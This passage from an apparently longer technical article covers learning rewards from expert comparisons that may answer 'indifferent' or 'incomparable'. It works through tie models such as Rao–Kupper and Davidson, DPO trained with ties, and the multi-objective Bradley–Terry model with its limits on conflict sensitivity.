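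With a partial order, the running totals must pass this test in every linear extension, and ten mutually unranked trajectories have 3,628,800 linear extensions. Drago and colleagues found no polynomial-time algorithm and conjecture that the problem is computationally hard. Because a policy is optimal if no other policy dominates it, Bianconi infers that checking optimality may also be intractable. He gives this as the theoretical reason for learning numerical rewards. Numerical rewards make the computation easier but introduce bias, because the learner must decide how much better one trajectory is than another when the expert has only said which is better.

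The conjecture is wrong, however, if one measures difficulty by the number of trajectories on the list. The top part of a linear extension is always an up-set, a set that contains everything better than any of its members, and every up-set is the top part of some linear extension. A policy therefore passes the test exactly when it gives every up-set at least as much probability as its rival does. *Stochastic monotonicity and realizable monotonicity* uses this condition to define a standard ordering of probability distributions. Volker Strassen published a theorem in 1965 that gives another way to check the condition, which is to see whether one can turn the rival's probabilities into the policy's by moving probability only from worse trajectories to better ones.

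In the four-trip example, a policy that produces A or B with equal chance dominates one that produces C or D with equal chance, because probability can move from C to A and from D to B. This holds even though A and D are incomparable. *Stochastic monotonicity from an Eulerian viewpoint* (2014) expresses the condition as the existence of a flow on a graph of the order, and *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport* (2026) expresses it as a transport problem whose minimum is zero. Standard algorithms solve these flow problems in polynomial time when they are finite. If policies may depend on the history, the distributions they can produce obey linear constraints, so a linear program can check whether a policy is optimal by searching for a distribution that dominates the one it produces.

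The direct approach is impractical because the list is too long. With 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps there can be $50^{20}$ trajectories, or about $10^{34}$, and no expert will compare more than a tiny fraction of them. Numerical rewards are still justified for that reason, and they also give scores to trajectories that the expert never saw.

### From whole trajectories to single steps

A utility vector that scores whole trajectories is still not enough for efficient planning. Drago and colleagues note that planning with general utilities is intractable, whereas standard algorithms work well with a reward for each step. But per-step rewards make a trajectory's utility a sum over its steps, and some preferences cannot be expressed as such a sum.

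Suppose a journey has two legs and the passenger wants exactly one rest stop. On each leg the car either stops (S) or does not (N), and the state does not record whether it has stopped before. The passenger considers SN and NS equally good, and both better than SS and NN, which are equally bad. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards on the two legs, then

$$\underbrace{r_1(S) + r_2(N)}_{SN} + \underbrace{r_1(N) + r_2(S)}_{NS} = \underbrace{r_1(S) + r_2(S)}_{SS} + \underbrace{r_1(N) + r_2(N)}_{NN}.$$

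The two good journeys together have the same total reward as the two bad ones, so they cannot both be better. Extra objectives do not help, because the totals are equal for each objective, but it does help to add "has already stopped" to the state.

When no exact reward exists, Drago and colleagues look for the closest one. They start from a realizer and choose the utilities and the rewards together to minimise the squared difference between them,

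$$\eta^* = \min_{\mathbf{u},\, \mathbf{r}} \|\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{B}\mathbf{r}\|^2.$$

The matrix $\mathbf{B}$ uses ones and zeros to record which actions each trajectory takes in which states and at which steps, so $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{r}$ lists the returns. On every objective, the best trajectory must have utility 1 and the worst 0, and neighbours in the ranking must differ by at least a fixed amount. Within those limits, the program can adjust the utilities to fit the rewards, since the expert's answers do not determine the size of the gaps between utilities. The problem is convex, and $\eta^*$ is zero if per-step rewards can represent the order.

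The choice of realizer can determine whether per-step rewards fit. Suppose the passenger instead leaves all four journeys unranked. One realizer is the ranking NN, NS, SN, SS and its reverse. A reward of 2 for stopping on the first leg and 1 for stopping on the second produces this ranking exactly, and the opposite signs produce its reverse. The ranking NN, SS, NS, SN and its reverse are an equally valid realizer, but no per-step reward produces either of them.

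Drago and colleagues measure the error from the approximation by comparing the policies that are Pareto-optimal under the utilities with those that are Pareto-optimal under the learned reward. They match each policy in the first set with the policy in the second that falls least short of it, adding up the shortfalls over the objectives, and take the largest total among the matches. They then repeat this with the utilities and the learned reward exchanged. The larger of the two numbers is at most $2\sqrt{m\eta^*}$.

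This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. For the passenger who wants one stop, the closest reward gives every journey ½, so $\eta^* = 4 \times \tfrac14 = 1$ and the bound is 2, although utilities only run from 0 to 1. The loss, as the paper defines it, is zero in this case, because every policy is optimal under a constant reward, including those that make exactly one stop. But an agent trained on that reward could equally end up never stopping. The bound also grows with the number of trajectories, since $\eta^*$ sums the squared errors over all of them. With one objective and an error of 0.01 on each of a million trajectories, the bound is 20. An intermediate step in the proof gives a much tighter bound of twice the largest error, or 0.02.

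### How many objectives should the learner assume?

Drago and colleagues (2026) assume that the number of objectives $d$ is known, as is common in multi-objective reinforcement learning. They argue that the engineer only has to know which criteria matter, such as speed and safety, and tell the expert what they are. This assumption is reasonable when the criteria are specified as part of the task. It fits less well with some of the cases Bianconi uses to motivate the approach, in which the designer does not fully know the objectives, or the expert judges well but cannot explain the reasoning.

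The order dimension would be a poor guide to $d$ even if it were easy to compute, because real answers contain mistakes. If an expert with a single objective once answers "incomparable" for two trips that are adjacent in their ranking, the dimension rises from one to two. Bianconi also points out that recorded answers need not be transitive. An expert may prefer A to B and B to C but call A and C incomparable, and no utility vector of any length can fit those three answers.

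Drago and colleagues mention a statistical alternative, held-out likelihood. The learner sets some comparisons aside, fits a probabilistic model to the rest with one objective, then two, then three, and computes the negative log-likelihood of the held-out answers each time. An extra objective lets the model fit more of the noise in the training data, so only held-out answers can show whether it improves prediction. The method does not need the exact order dimension and tolerates occasional mistakes in the answers, but its result still depends on which pairs the expert compared. If the expert only compares trips like $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, a third objective may not improve prediction even though the passenger has three concerns.

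## What is lost when unranked pairs are discarded or counted as ties?

A learner with a single reward cannot use the answer "incomparable". Whoever prepares the data must drop the pair, record it as a tie, or remove that option from the form so that the expert has to choose another.

Christiano and colleagues probably lost little by discarding unranked pairs in 2017. They told raters to click "can't tell" if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate, and to do so as rarely as possible. They expected many of these clicks when a pendulum had swung off the side of the screen. They had also settled some conflicts between criteria in advance. For example, a hopping robot should above all move to the right, and its height mattered only if two clips were roughly equal in that respect.

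Developers of language models also commonly drop ties, according to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The blog post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* says that some companies seem to ask annotators to mark ties and then leave those pairs out of training.

### Adding a tie to Bradley–Terry

Statisticians worked out how to use ties decades ago. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed in 1967 that a judge declares a tie when the difference falls below a threshold of perception, $\alpha \ge 0$. If $z = R(\tau) - R(\tau')$ is the difference in return, their model gives

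$$P(\succ) = \sigma(z - \alpha), \qquad P(\prec) = \sigma(-z - \alpha), \qquad P(\approx) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(z-\alpha)\,\sigma(-z-\alpha).$$

A larger $\alpha$ means a less sensitive judge and more ties. At $\alpha = 0$ there are no ties, and the model is Bradley–Terry.

Roger Davidson started from a different requirement in 1970. The odds between the two wins should stay at $e^z$, as in Bradley–Terry, however common ties are. Davidson also wanted the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. Together these give

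$$P(\succ) = \frac{e^{z/2}}{e^{z/2} + e^{-z/2} + \nu}, \qquad P(\approx) = \frac{\nu}{e^{z/2} + e^{-z/2} + \nu},$$

where $\nu \ge 0$ sets how common ties are. (The multi-objective model of Drago and colleagues contains this one as a special case.)

Suppose that two equally good trajectories tie half the time, which means $\alpha = \log 3$ in Rao and Kupper's model and $\nu = 2$ in Davidson's. If one trajectory is better by 2, Rao and Kupper's model gives it a 71% chance of winning and a 25% chance of a tie, while Davidson's gives 53% and 39%.

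The harm from dropping ties depends on which model the judges follow. If they follow Davidson's, the remaining answers keep the right odds, so a Bradley–Terry fit recovers the true gap of 2 and only loses precision. If they follow Rao and Kupper's, the same fit estimates a gap of 2.8. Counting a tie as half a vote for each side also distorts the scale. With Davidson's judges and $\nu = 2$, it halves every gap exactly, which would not change which policy is best, since multiplying a reward by a positive constant never does.

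### Ties in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It treats a response as having high reward if the trained model gives it a higher probability than a reference model does. The reference is usually the same model before DPO training. The margin, which is the difference between two responses' implied rewards, replaces $z$ in the Bradley–Terry formula.

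Chen and colleagues put the Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas in its place. In one experiment, they had a 7-billion-parameter model translate each Chinese sentence in a set 32 times and scored the results with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They used the best and worst translations of each sentence as a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tied pair. They did the same for French. For summaries of Reddit posts, they chose as ties the pairs with the smallest margins under an earlier DPO model.

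Ordinary DPO needs a winner in every pair, so it had to treat the slightly better response in each tied pair as the winner. Adding these pairs to its training data made translations and summaries worse. Versions of DPO that used either tie formula avoided this decline. They did about as well as DPO trained only on clear pairs, while staying closer to the reference model. The published version of the paper also reports gains over DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

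Chen and colleagues used the margins to sort new translation pairs into clear and tied. DPO trained only on clear pairs recognised 87% of the clear pairs but 33% of the ties, while the Rao–Kupper version, trained on both, recognised about 75% and 72%. On tied pairs, the margins had a standard deviation of 13 after clear-only training, against 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version. A margin of 13 in either direction means near certainty, so a learner that never sees close pairs in training may strongly prefer one side of a close pair for no good reason.

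### What the dropped conflicts would have shown

Those ties were pairs of similar quality. Dropping pairs in which the objectives conflict causes a further problem. Suppose an expert follows Pareto dominance without error, and a learner drops every unranked pair and fits the single reward $a \cdot \text{speed} + b \cdot \text{safety}$. In each remaining pair, the better trip is at least as good on both objectives, so any positive $a$ and $b$ reproduce all the expert's answers. The data contain no information about how much safety a unit of speed is worth, but the fitted reward still implies a specific value.

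In practice, details that nobody chose determine that number. Suppose the closest surviving pairs differ by (2, 0) and (0, 1) in speed and safety, and the learner applies a very weak penalty to large weights, a common way to stop them growing without limit. The fit then approaches the weights that make the smallest lead as large as possible, which puts twice as much weight on safety as on speed. If the closest pairs instead differed by (1, 0) and (0, 2), speed would get twice as much weight as safety. For the policies from the first section, with expected utilities (9, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 9), the first dataset leads to choosing (2, 9) and the second to choosing (9, 2).

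Noise in the expert's answers helps a little, but the learner then infers the exchange rate between dimensions from mistakes on easy pairs rather than from trade-offs the expert has made. If the expert has no fixed weights, there is no exchange rate to find, and the unranked pairs were the evidence that none exists.

### What happens when conflicts count as ties

Recording the conflicts as ties keeps them in the data but misrepresents what they show about the reward. As *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* points out, a tie constrains a linear reward much more than a preference does. A tie requires the weights to lie on a plane, while a preference only confines them to one side of it. If the expert declines to rank two trips that differ by (2, −2), a tie label requires $a = b$. If the expert also declines to rank a pair that differs by (4, −1), the label requires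 $b = 4a$, and both can hold only if the reward ignores speed and safety. When the data also includes clear preferences, the fit has to compromise, and the exchange rate between speed and safety depends on which conflicts the dataset happens to contain.

The same fault appears without any features in the small-improvement test, where the expert prefers trip A+ to trip A but can rank neither against B. Suppose the learner sees the three pairs equally often, gives each trip its own score and counts each unranked pair as half a vote for each trip. The Bradley–Terry fit then puts A+ 0.76 above B, and B 0.76 above A. It predicts that the expert will pick A+ over B 68% of the time, and B over A just as often, although the expert can rank neither pair. It also predicts that the expert will pick A+ over A only 82% of the time, although the expert always prefers A+.

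With Rao and Kupper's threshold, as with the single-utility threshold described earlier, a pair can remain tied after one small improvement to one of the options, but not after an improvement of more than twice the threshold.

Real ties can be very useful, so confusing them with incomparable pairs does more harm. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) add pairs that are equal in everything that matters but differ in irrelevant details. They pick the winner at random, so the loss on such a pair is lowest when the margin is zero. In their test, a small language model recommended hotels after training on data in which irrelevant details, such as lobby size, correlated with quality. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 64% when they reversed that correlation. With ties added to the training data, it fell only from 92% to 87%.

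Training on a tie shrinks the weights of the features that differ between the two options. This works when those features are irrelevant, but in a conflict between speed and safety, they are the ones the expert cares about. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tie has no effect where the model is already indifferent, and recommends selecting the ties with the largest margins, where the model most strongly prefers one option. The paper makes its ties by altering a response in ways that should not change its quality. If the ties were instead human labels that included conflicts, the same rule would favour the conflicts with the largest margins.

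However, some evidence suggests that training on conflicting pairs as ties can help. Chen's conference slides describe a translation test in which the "ties" were responses that different quality metrics ranked differently. Training on them as ties improved the results on every metric.

A likely explanation is that a tie label has a different effect in DPO than in a reward model for trajectories. Chen and colleagues show that when the odds for a pair are even, the ideal DPO policy keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for the two responses. Training on a tie label therefore favors leaving those relative probabilities unchanged, which is a sensible default when the metrics disagree. A reward model for trajectories has no reference model, so the same label trains it to score the two trips as equally good.

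### One score behind several criteria

If the form offers neither "incomparable" nor a tie, the expert may answer by whichever criterion they have in mind at that moment. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such answers ranks the options by Borda count, provided that each option has its own single score and all pairs appear equally often. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

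The reason is short. Write $s_x$ for the score of option $x$ and $p(x, y)$ for the share of answers that favour $x$ over $y$. At the minimum of the loss,

$$\sum_{y \neq x} \sigma(s_x - s_y) = \sum_{y \neq x} p(x, y) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The fit must match each option's total wins but not its record against any particular other option, and an option with more wins must get a higher score.

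This makes the ranking of two trips depend on which other trips are in the data. Suppose trips X, Y and Z have (speed, safety) utilities (0, 3), (3, 2) and (1, 0), and the expert goes by safety in 60% of comparisons and by speed in the rest. X beats Y 60% of the time and Z 60% of the time, so its win rates sum to 1.2. Y beats X 40% of the time and always beats Z, so its win rates sum to 1.4. The fit therefore ranks Y above X, although the expert usually picks X over Y. Without Z in the data, the fit would rank X first.

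Borda count at least respects unanimity here, because an option that is better on every criterion collects more wins. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this guarantee fails when the reward must be linear in features. A fitted reward can then rank one option above another even though everyone in the data prefers the second.

The same thing can happen when a single expert uses two criteria. Suppose the expert goes by speed 60% of the time and by safety otherwise, and the pairs differ in speed and safety by (5, −1) or (1, −5), equally often. The faster trip wins 60% of the time in both kinds of pair, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.41. The weights must therefore satisfy $5a - b = 0.41$ and $a - 5b = 0.41$, which gives $a = 0.07$ and $b = -0.07$, so the fitted reward penalises safety. Suppose we then add one pair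 that differs by (0.1, 1) for every twenty conflicts, and the expert always prefers the faster and safer trip. The weights barely change, and the fitted reward still ranks that pair incorrectly.

### The case for discarding

In that last example, dropping the conflicts would have been better than forcing an answer, because the clear pairs alone give safety a positive weight. Discarding can also be the least harmful option when a label is unreliable. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that current practice does not separate conflict from confusion, so a learner that keeps every "can't tell" must treat them all as one or the other.

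Labels from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two anonymous language models, show how hard it can be to tell why a pair was left unranked. Voters can pick either answer, call a tie, or say that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. About 17% of the votes were "both are bad". Within the same pair of models, the share of these votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties did not change. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes also held steady. The "both are bad" label seems to reflect voters' rising standards for an acceptable answer. A learner that treated it as a sign of conflict between objectives would infer growing conflict even though the models had stayed the same.

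Arena's tie button is also ambiguous because a tie can mean either equal quality or a conflict between criteria. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), the median tie rate among well-sampled pairs of models is 11.4%, rising to 21.1% among closely matched ones. This increase fits both explanations equally well, because two models that each win on different criteria will also look closely matched overall.

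Discarding unranked pairs also keeps the loss convex, and so easy to minimise. With a linear reward, the Bradley–Terry loss stays convex even when it is extended with Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's model of ties. In the model that Drago and colleagues propose, the loss is convex for three of the four answers, but not for pairs labelled "incomparable".

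## How can one model assign probabilities to all four answers?

To learn from every answer, a learner needs a formula that turns the utility difference $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ into four probabilities that sum to one. Many formulas could do this, so Drago and colleagues first set out how a reasonable one should behave, then build their multi-objective Bradley–Terry (MOBT) model.

### Requirements

Let $f(\circ \mid \boldsymbol{\delta})$ be the probability of answer $\circ$ given $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be a list of $d$ ones. The basic requirements specify which answer must be most likely in each of four situations.

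| Utility difference | Example (speed, safety) | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| $x\mathbf{1}$, as $x$ grows without limit | (100, 100) | First is better |
| $-x\mathbf{1}$, as $x$ grows without limit | (−100, −100) | Second is better |
| $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ shrinks to zero | (0, 0) | Indifferent |
| $x\mathbf{t}$, as $x$ grows without limit, where $\mathbf{t}$ contains both +1s and −1s | (100, −100) | Incomparable |

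In symbols, the last row requires

$$\arg\max_{\circ}\ \lim_{x \to \infty} f(\circ \mid x\mathbf{t}) = \{\parallel\} \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{t} \in \{-1, 1\}^d \text{ except } \mathbf{1} \text{ and } -\mathbf{1}.$$

With two objectives there are two such mixed directions, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). With three there are six.

The requirements allow mistakes because they only determine which answer is most likely. In a stricter version, Bianconi had required the right answer to reach a probability of 100% in all four situations, without the probabilities oscillating between situations. "Incomparable" must also have probability zero whenever one trajectory leads by the same amount on every objective, since a single score could describe such a pair. A formula that gives every answer a nonzero probability can only approach these conditions.

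Two further requirements concern individual pairs. Symmetry means that showing the two trajectories in the opposite order exchanges the probabilities of "first is better" and "second is better" and leaves the other two alone:

$$f(\succ \mid \boldsymbol{\delta}) = f(\prec \mid -\boldsymbol{\delta}), \qquad f(\approx \mid \boldsymbol{\delta}) = f(\approx \mid -\boldsymbol{\delta}), \qquad f(\parallel \mid \boldsymbol{\delta}) = f(\parallel \mid -\boldsymbol{\delta}).$$

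This rules out an expert who tends to favour whichever clip comes first. Statisticians have models for such habits. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) describes one, a 1977 extension of Bradley–Terry by Davidson and Beaver, which adds a term for advantages such as playing white in chess.

The other requirement, dominance compliance, covers pairs like (2, 0), in which one trajectory Pareto-dominates the other. If the first dominates, then

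$$f(\succ \mid \boldsymbol{\delta}) > f(\prec \mid \boldsymbol{\delta}) \quad \text{and} \quad f(\succ \mid \boldsymbol{\delta}) > f(\parallel \mid \boldsymbol{\delta}),$$

and the mirror image holds when the second trajectory dominates. A clear preference does not have to beat "indifferent", because two trajectories that are close enough to equal should mostly get that answer even if one is slightly better on everything.

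### Building the model

The MOBT model is a softmax. It gives each answer a score, takes the exponential of each score, and divides by the total. Bradley–Terry already has this form. If the difference in return is $z$, the scores are $z/2$ and $-z/2$, and

$$\frac{e^{z/2}}{e^{z/2} + e^{-z/2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} = \sigma(z).$$

With several objectives, Drago and colleagues replace $z$ with the sum of the entries of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. This sum is the difference in aggregate utility (utility summed over all objectives) between the two trajectories. "Indifferent" gets a constant score $\alpha$, which exceeds the other scores only when $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is close to zero.

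The score for "incomparable" should be low when the objectives agree and high when they conflict. If one trajectory leads by the same amount on every objective, the point $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ in $d$-dimensional space lies on the diagonal, a straight line through the origin. When the objectives conflict, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ lies off this line, so Drago and colleagues measure conflict by the distance from the diagonal.

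The nearest point on the diagonal has the average $\bar{\delta}$ of the entries in every position, because the shortest path to a line meets it at a right angle. Subtracting that point from $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ leaves the conflict component, whose length is the distance:

$$D(\boldsymbol{\delta}) = \|\boldsymbol{\delta} - \bar{\delta}\,\mathbf{1}\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} (\delta_i - \bar{\delta})^2}.$$

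This distance equals $\sqrt{d}$ times the standard deviation of the entries. For two objectives, it simplifies to $|\delta_1 - \delta_2|/\sqrt{2}$, so (2, 2) has distance 0 and (2, −2) has distance 2.83.

The four scores are then

$$h_{\succ} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\prec} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \qquad h_{\approx} = \alpha, \qquad h_{\parallel} = \gamma D(\boldsymbol{\delta}) + \beta,$$

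and the probability of each answer is

$$f(\circ \mid \boldsymbol{\delta}) = \frac{e^{h_\circ}}{e^{h_\succ} + e^{h_\prec} + e^{h_\approx} + e^{h_\parallel}}.$$

The conflict sensitivity $\gamma > 0$ sets how strongly disagreement among the objectives raises the chance of "incomparable". The constant $\beta$ is the expert's tendency to give that answer regardless of the trajectories. Drago and colleagues assume $\alpha > 0 \ge \beta$, which makes "indifferent" the most likely answer when $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is zero. Symmetry holds because reversing the pair changes the sign of the sum but not the distance.

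The odds of "first is better" against "second is better" are $e^{\sum_i \delta_i}$, whatever the values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Davidson's model of ties has the same property, which *Paired comparison models* describes as an advantage because adding ties then does not distort the comparison of the two competitors' wins and losses.

With several objectives, though, this property is a substantial assumption about the expert. For a pair of trips that differs by (10, −4) in speed and safety, with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the model gives "incomparable" an 86% chance. But if the expert does rank the pair, the odds are about 400 to 1 in favor of the faster trip. An expert with no fixed way to weigh speed against safety would have no reason to favor the faster trip so strongly. In effect, the model assumes that the expert values one unit of every objective equally,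 and that conflict between objectives only affects how often the expert declines to rank a pair.

### The four pairs of trips again

With the same parameter values, the pairs of trips from the first section get these probabilities:

| Utility difference (speed, safety) | First is better | Second is better | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 66% | 1% | 24% | 9% |
| (2, −2) | 11% | 11% | 31% | 47% |
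| (0, 0) | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| (2, 0) | 35% | 5% | 35% | 26% |

For (2, −2), the sum is 0 and the distance is 2.83, so the scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1.41. Their exponentials are 1, 1, 2.72 and 4.11, which add up to 8.83. The fourth answer's probability is 4.11 divided by 8.83, or 47%.

A learner with one summed reward could not distinguish (2, −2) from (0, 0), because both sum to zero. In this model, changing (0, 0) to (2, −2) raises the probability of "incomparable" from 17% to 47% and lowers the probability of "indifferent" from 48% to 31%.

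This expert is very noisy, partly because the utilities are small. If every utility were five times larger, the first pair would become (10, 10) and the expert would answer "first is better" more than 99.9% of the time. The second pair would become (10, −10) and the expert would answer "incomparable" 99.6% of the time. For two equally good trips, the expert would still answer "indifferent" only 48% of the time, because five times zero is still zero. Raising $\alpha$ to 3 and lowering $\beta$ to −3 would increase this to 91%.

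In the (2, 0) pair, "first is better" and "indifferent" are equally likely because both have a score of 1. When the first option's lead grows to (10, 0), "first is better" gets 80%, "incomparable" 19% and "indifferent" about 1%.

The probabilities also change gradually where Pareto dominance changes abruptly. If the first trip is 2 units less safe than the second and goes from 0.1 units slower to 0.1 units faster, the chance of "second is better" falls only from 36% to 33%, and the chance of "incomparable" rises from 25% to 27%.

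### How sensitive to conflict can the model be?

Distance from the diagonal measures how far apart the entries of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ are, but the objectives conflict only when the entries have opposite signs. The pairs (2, −2) and (6, 2) both have distance 2.83, although the first trip in the (6, 2) pair is better on both objectives. The model gets the (6, 2) pair right only because the score for "first is better", 4, is higher than the score for "incomparable", 1.41.

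If $\gamma$ is too large, the preference no longer has the highest score. At $\gamma = 1$, when the first trip leads by (10, 0), "first is better" scores 5 and "incomparable" scores 7.07, so the model assigns "incomparable" a probability of 89% even though the first trip dominates the second.

To find the largest acceptable $\gamma$, suppose that the first trajectory dominates and that its leads add up to $s$. Its preference score is $s/2$. The squared distance is $\sum_i \delta_i^2 - s^2/d$, which is largest when the whole lead is on a single objective. The distance is then $s\sqrt{(d-1)/d}$. With $\beta$ at zero, its highest allowed value, the preference wins in this worst case if

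$$\gamma s \sqrt{\frac{d-1}{d}} < \frac{s}{2}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \gamma < \frac{\sqrt{d}}{2\sqrt{d-1}}.$$

There is also a smallest acceptable $\gamma$, because "incomparable" must win in every mixed direction. Take a direction with $n$ entries of +1 and $d - n$ entries of −1. As the gaps grow, the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stop mattering, and the steepest score wins. The better of the two preference scores grows at the rate $|2n - d|/2$, and the score for "incomparable" at the rate $2\gamma\sqrt{n(d-n)/d}$. The hardest case is a trajectory that wins on all objectives but one, which gives

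$$\gamma > \frac{(d-2)\sqrt{d}}{4\sqrt{d-1}}.$$

| Number of objectives | $\gamma$ must be above | $\gamma$ must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.707 |
| 3 | 0.306 | 0.612 |
| 4 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| 5 | 0.839 | 0.559 |

The lower limit is always $(d-2)/2$ times the upper one, so they meet at four objectives and no $\gamma$ satisfies both from there on.

With four objectives, $\boldsymbol{\delta} = (2, 0, 0, 0)$ is a clean win and $\boldsymbol{\delta} = (1, 1, 1, -1)$ is a conflict, but both have a sum of 2 and a distance of $\sqrt{3}$. The model uses only the sum and the distance, so it must give both pairs the same probabilities. Any other formula based only on these two numbers would have the same problem.

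Something similar happens with three objectives, where (3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, −1) have the same sum and distance. This breaks none of the requirements, because they do not specify how the expert should answer when the loss is smaller than the gains. With two objectives, the sum and distance determine the entries of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ but not their order, so a conflict never gets the same probabilities as a clean win.

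For four or more objectives, Drago and colleagues keep the requirement on mixed directions and give up dominance compliance. The violations of dominance get worse as the number of objectives grows. With ten objectives, $\gamma$ must be above 2.1. The model then assigns "incomparable" a probability of over 90% (with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$) when one trip is better by 2 on a single objective and equal on the other nine.

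Inside the allowed range for two objectives, $\gamma$ sets how large a loss the expert will overlook. With $\beta = 0$, "first is better" is likelier than "incomparable" as long as the first trip's loss on one objective is less than a fraction

$$\frac{1 - \sqrt{2}\,\gamma}{1 + \sqrt{2}\,\gamma}$$

of its gain on the other. This is 17% at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 40% at $\gamma = 0.3$. A trip that is 10 units faster and 1 unit less safe therefore gets "first is better" 64% of the time and "incomparable" 35% of the time at $\gamma = 0.5$. Bianconi considers this kind of tolerance desirable, since a real expert may well prefer a trip that is much better in one respect and slightly worse in another, but grants that it is highly subjective. To imitate an expert who follows Pareto dominance strictly, $\gamma$ would have to be close to 0.707.

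These limits describe what a given utility difference should mean. The answers alone cannot determine $\gamma$, because doubling $\gamma$ and halving the conflict component of every utility vector leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

### With one objective

When $d = 1$, there is only one objective and so no conflict between objectives. The distance is always zero, and the score for "incomparable" is the constant $\beta$. Setting $\beta = -\infty$ removes that answer and leaves the scores $\delta/2$, $-\delta/2$ and $\alpha$, which give Davidson's model of ties with $\nu = e^{\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 1$, two equally good trajectories tie 58% of the time. Setting $\alpha = -\infty$ as well removes ties and gives the Bradley–Terry model.

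If $\beta$ stays finite, a one-objective expert answers "indifferent" and "incomparable" in the same ratio, $e^{\alpha - \beta}$, for every pair. Knowing which of the two answers the expert gave therefore adds no information about the trajectories.

### Models A, B and C

The MOBT model developed from three candidate softmax models in Bianconi's December 2025 thesis. In the table, $s$ is the sum of the entries of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, $D$ is the distance from the diagonal, and $a$ and $K$ are constants that the learner fits to the data.

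| Answer | Score in Model A | Score in Model B | Score in Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First is better | $s/\sqrt{d}$ | $s + a$ | $s$ |
| Second is better | $-s/\sqrt{d}$ | $-s + a$ | $-s$ |
| Indifferent | $K$ | $K$ | not available |
| Incomparable | $D - a$ | $\mathbf{v}^\top\boldsymbol{\delta}$ for each mixed direction $\mathbf{v}$ | $K$ |

**Model A** is the closest to the MOBT model but has no $\gamma$. Multiplying all its utilities by $2/\sqrt{d}$ turns it into an MOBT model with $\gamma$ fixed at $\sqrt{d}/2$. For two objectives, $\gamma$ is 0.707, which equals the upper limit, and any positive $a$ ensures dominance compliance. For three objectives, $\gamma$ is 0.866, above the limit of 0.612, so a large enough lead on a single objective makes "incomparable" the most likely answer.

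With seven or more objectives, Model A fails the strict conditions in some mixed directions. For example, if the first trajectory wins by $x$ on six objectives and loses by $x$ on the seventh, "first is better" scores $1.89x$ and "incomparable" scores $1.85x - a$. Bianconi presents the model as meeting all of the strict conditions except one, which requires the chance of "incomparable" to be zero on the diagonal. The model only approaches zero there as $a$ grows.

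**Model B** scores every mixed direction separately and sums the exponentials of the scores to get the weight of "incomparable". With two objectives, the scores are $\delta_1 - \delta_2$ and $\delta_2 - \delta_1$. In general, the score $\mathbf{v}^\top\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is largest when the signs in $\mathbf{v}$ match those in $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, so the weight depends on whether the entries of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ disagree in sign, which the distance does not measure.

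As a result, Model B can satisfy dominance compliance for any number of objectives. There are $2^d - 2$ mixed directions, and if $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ has no negative entries, each scores at most $s$. The weight of "incomparable" is therefore less than $(2^d - 2)e^{s}$, and "first is better" is more likely than "incomparable" whenever $a \ge \log(2^d - 2)$. This threshold is 0.69 for two objectives and 2.64 for four. Setting $K$ above $a$ then makes "indifferent" the most likely answer when $\boldsymbol{\delta} = \mathbf{0}$.

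Bianconi nevertheless treats Models A and B as equally expressive. The thesis prefers A because computing B takes about $2^d$ steps, or over a million for 20 objectives. That cost is avoidable, because the sum over all sign patterns factorises:

$$\sum_{\mathbf{v} \in \{-1,1\}^d} e^{\mathbf{v}^\top \boldsymbol{\delta}} = \prod_{i=1}^{d} \left(e^{\delta_i} + e^{-\delta_i}\right).$$

Subtracting $e^{s}$ and $e^{-s}$ leaves the weight of "incomparable", so the work grows only in proportion to $d$.

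The product in Model B has a simple interpretation when $a = 0$ and there is no "indifferent" answer. The chance of "first is better" is then $\prod_i \sigma(2\delta_i)$, which is the chance that separate Bradley–Terry choices, one on each objective, all favour the first trajectory. The expert ranks the pair when these choices are unanimous and otherwise answers "incomparable". A positive $a$ makes the expert overlook losses up to a fixed size, about $a/2$ when there are two objectives and the gain on the other is large. In the MOBT model, the tolerated loss instead grows with the gain.

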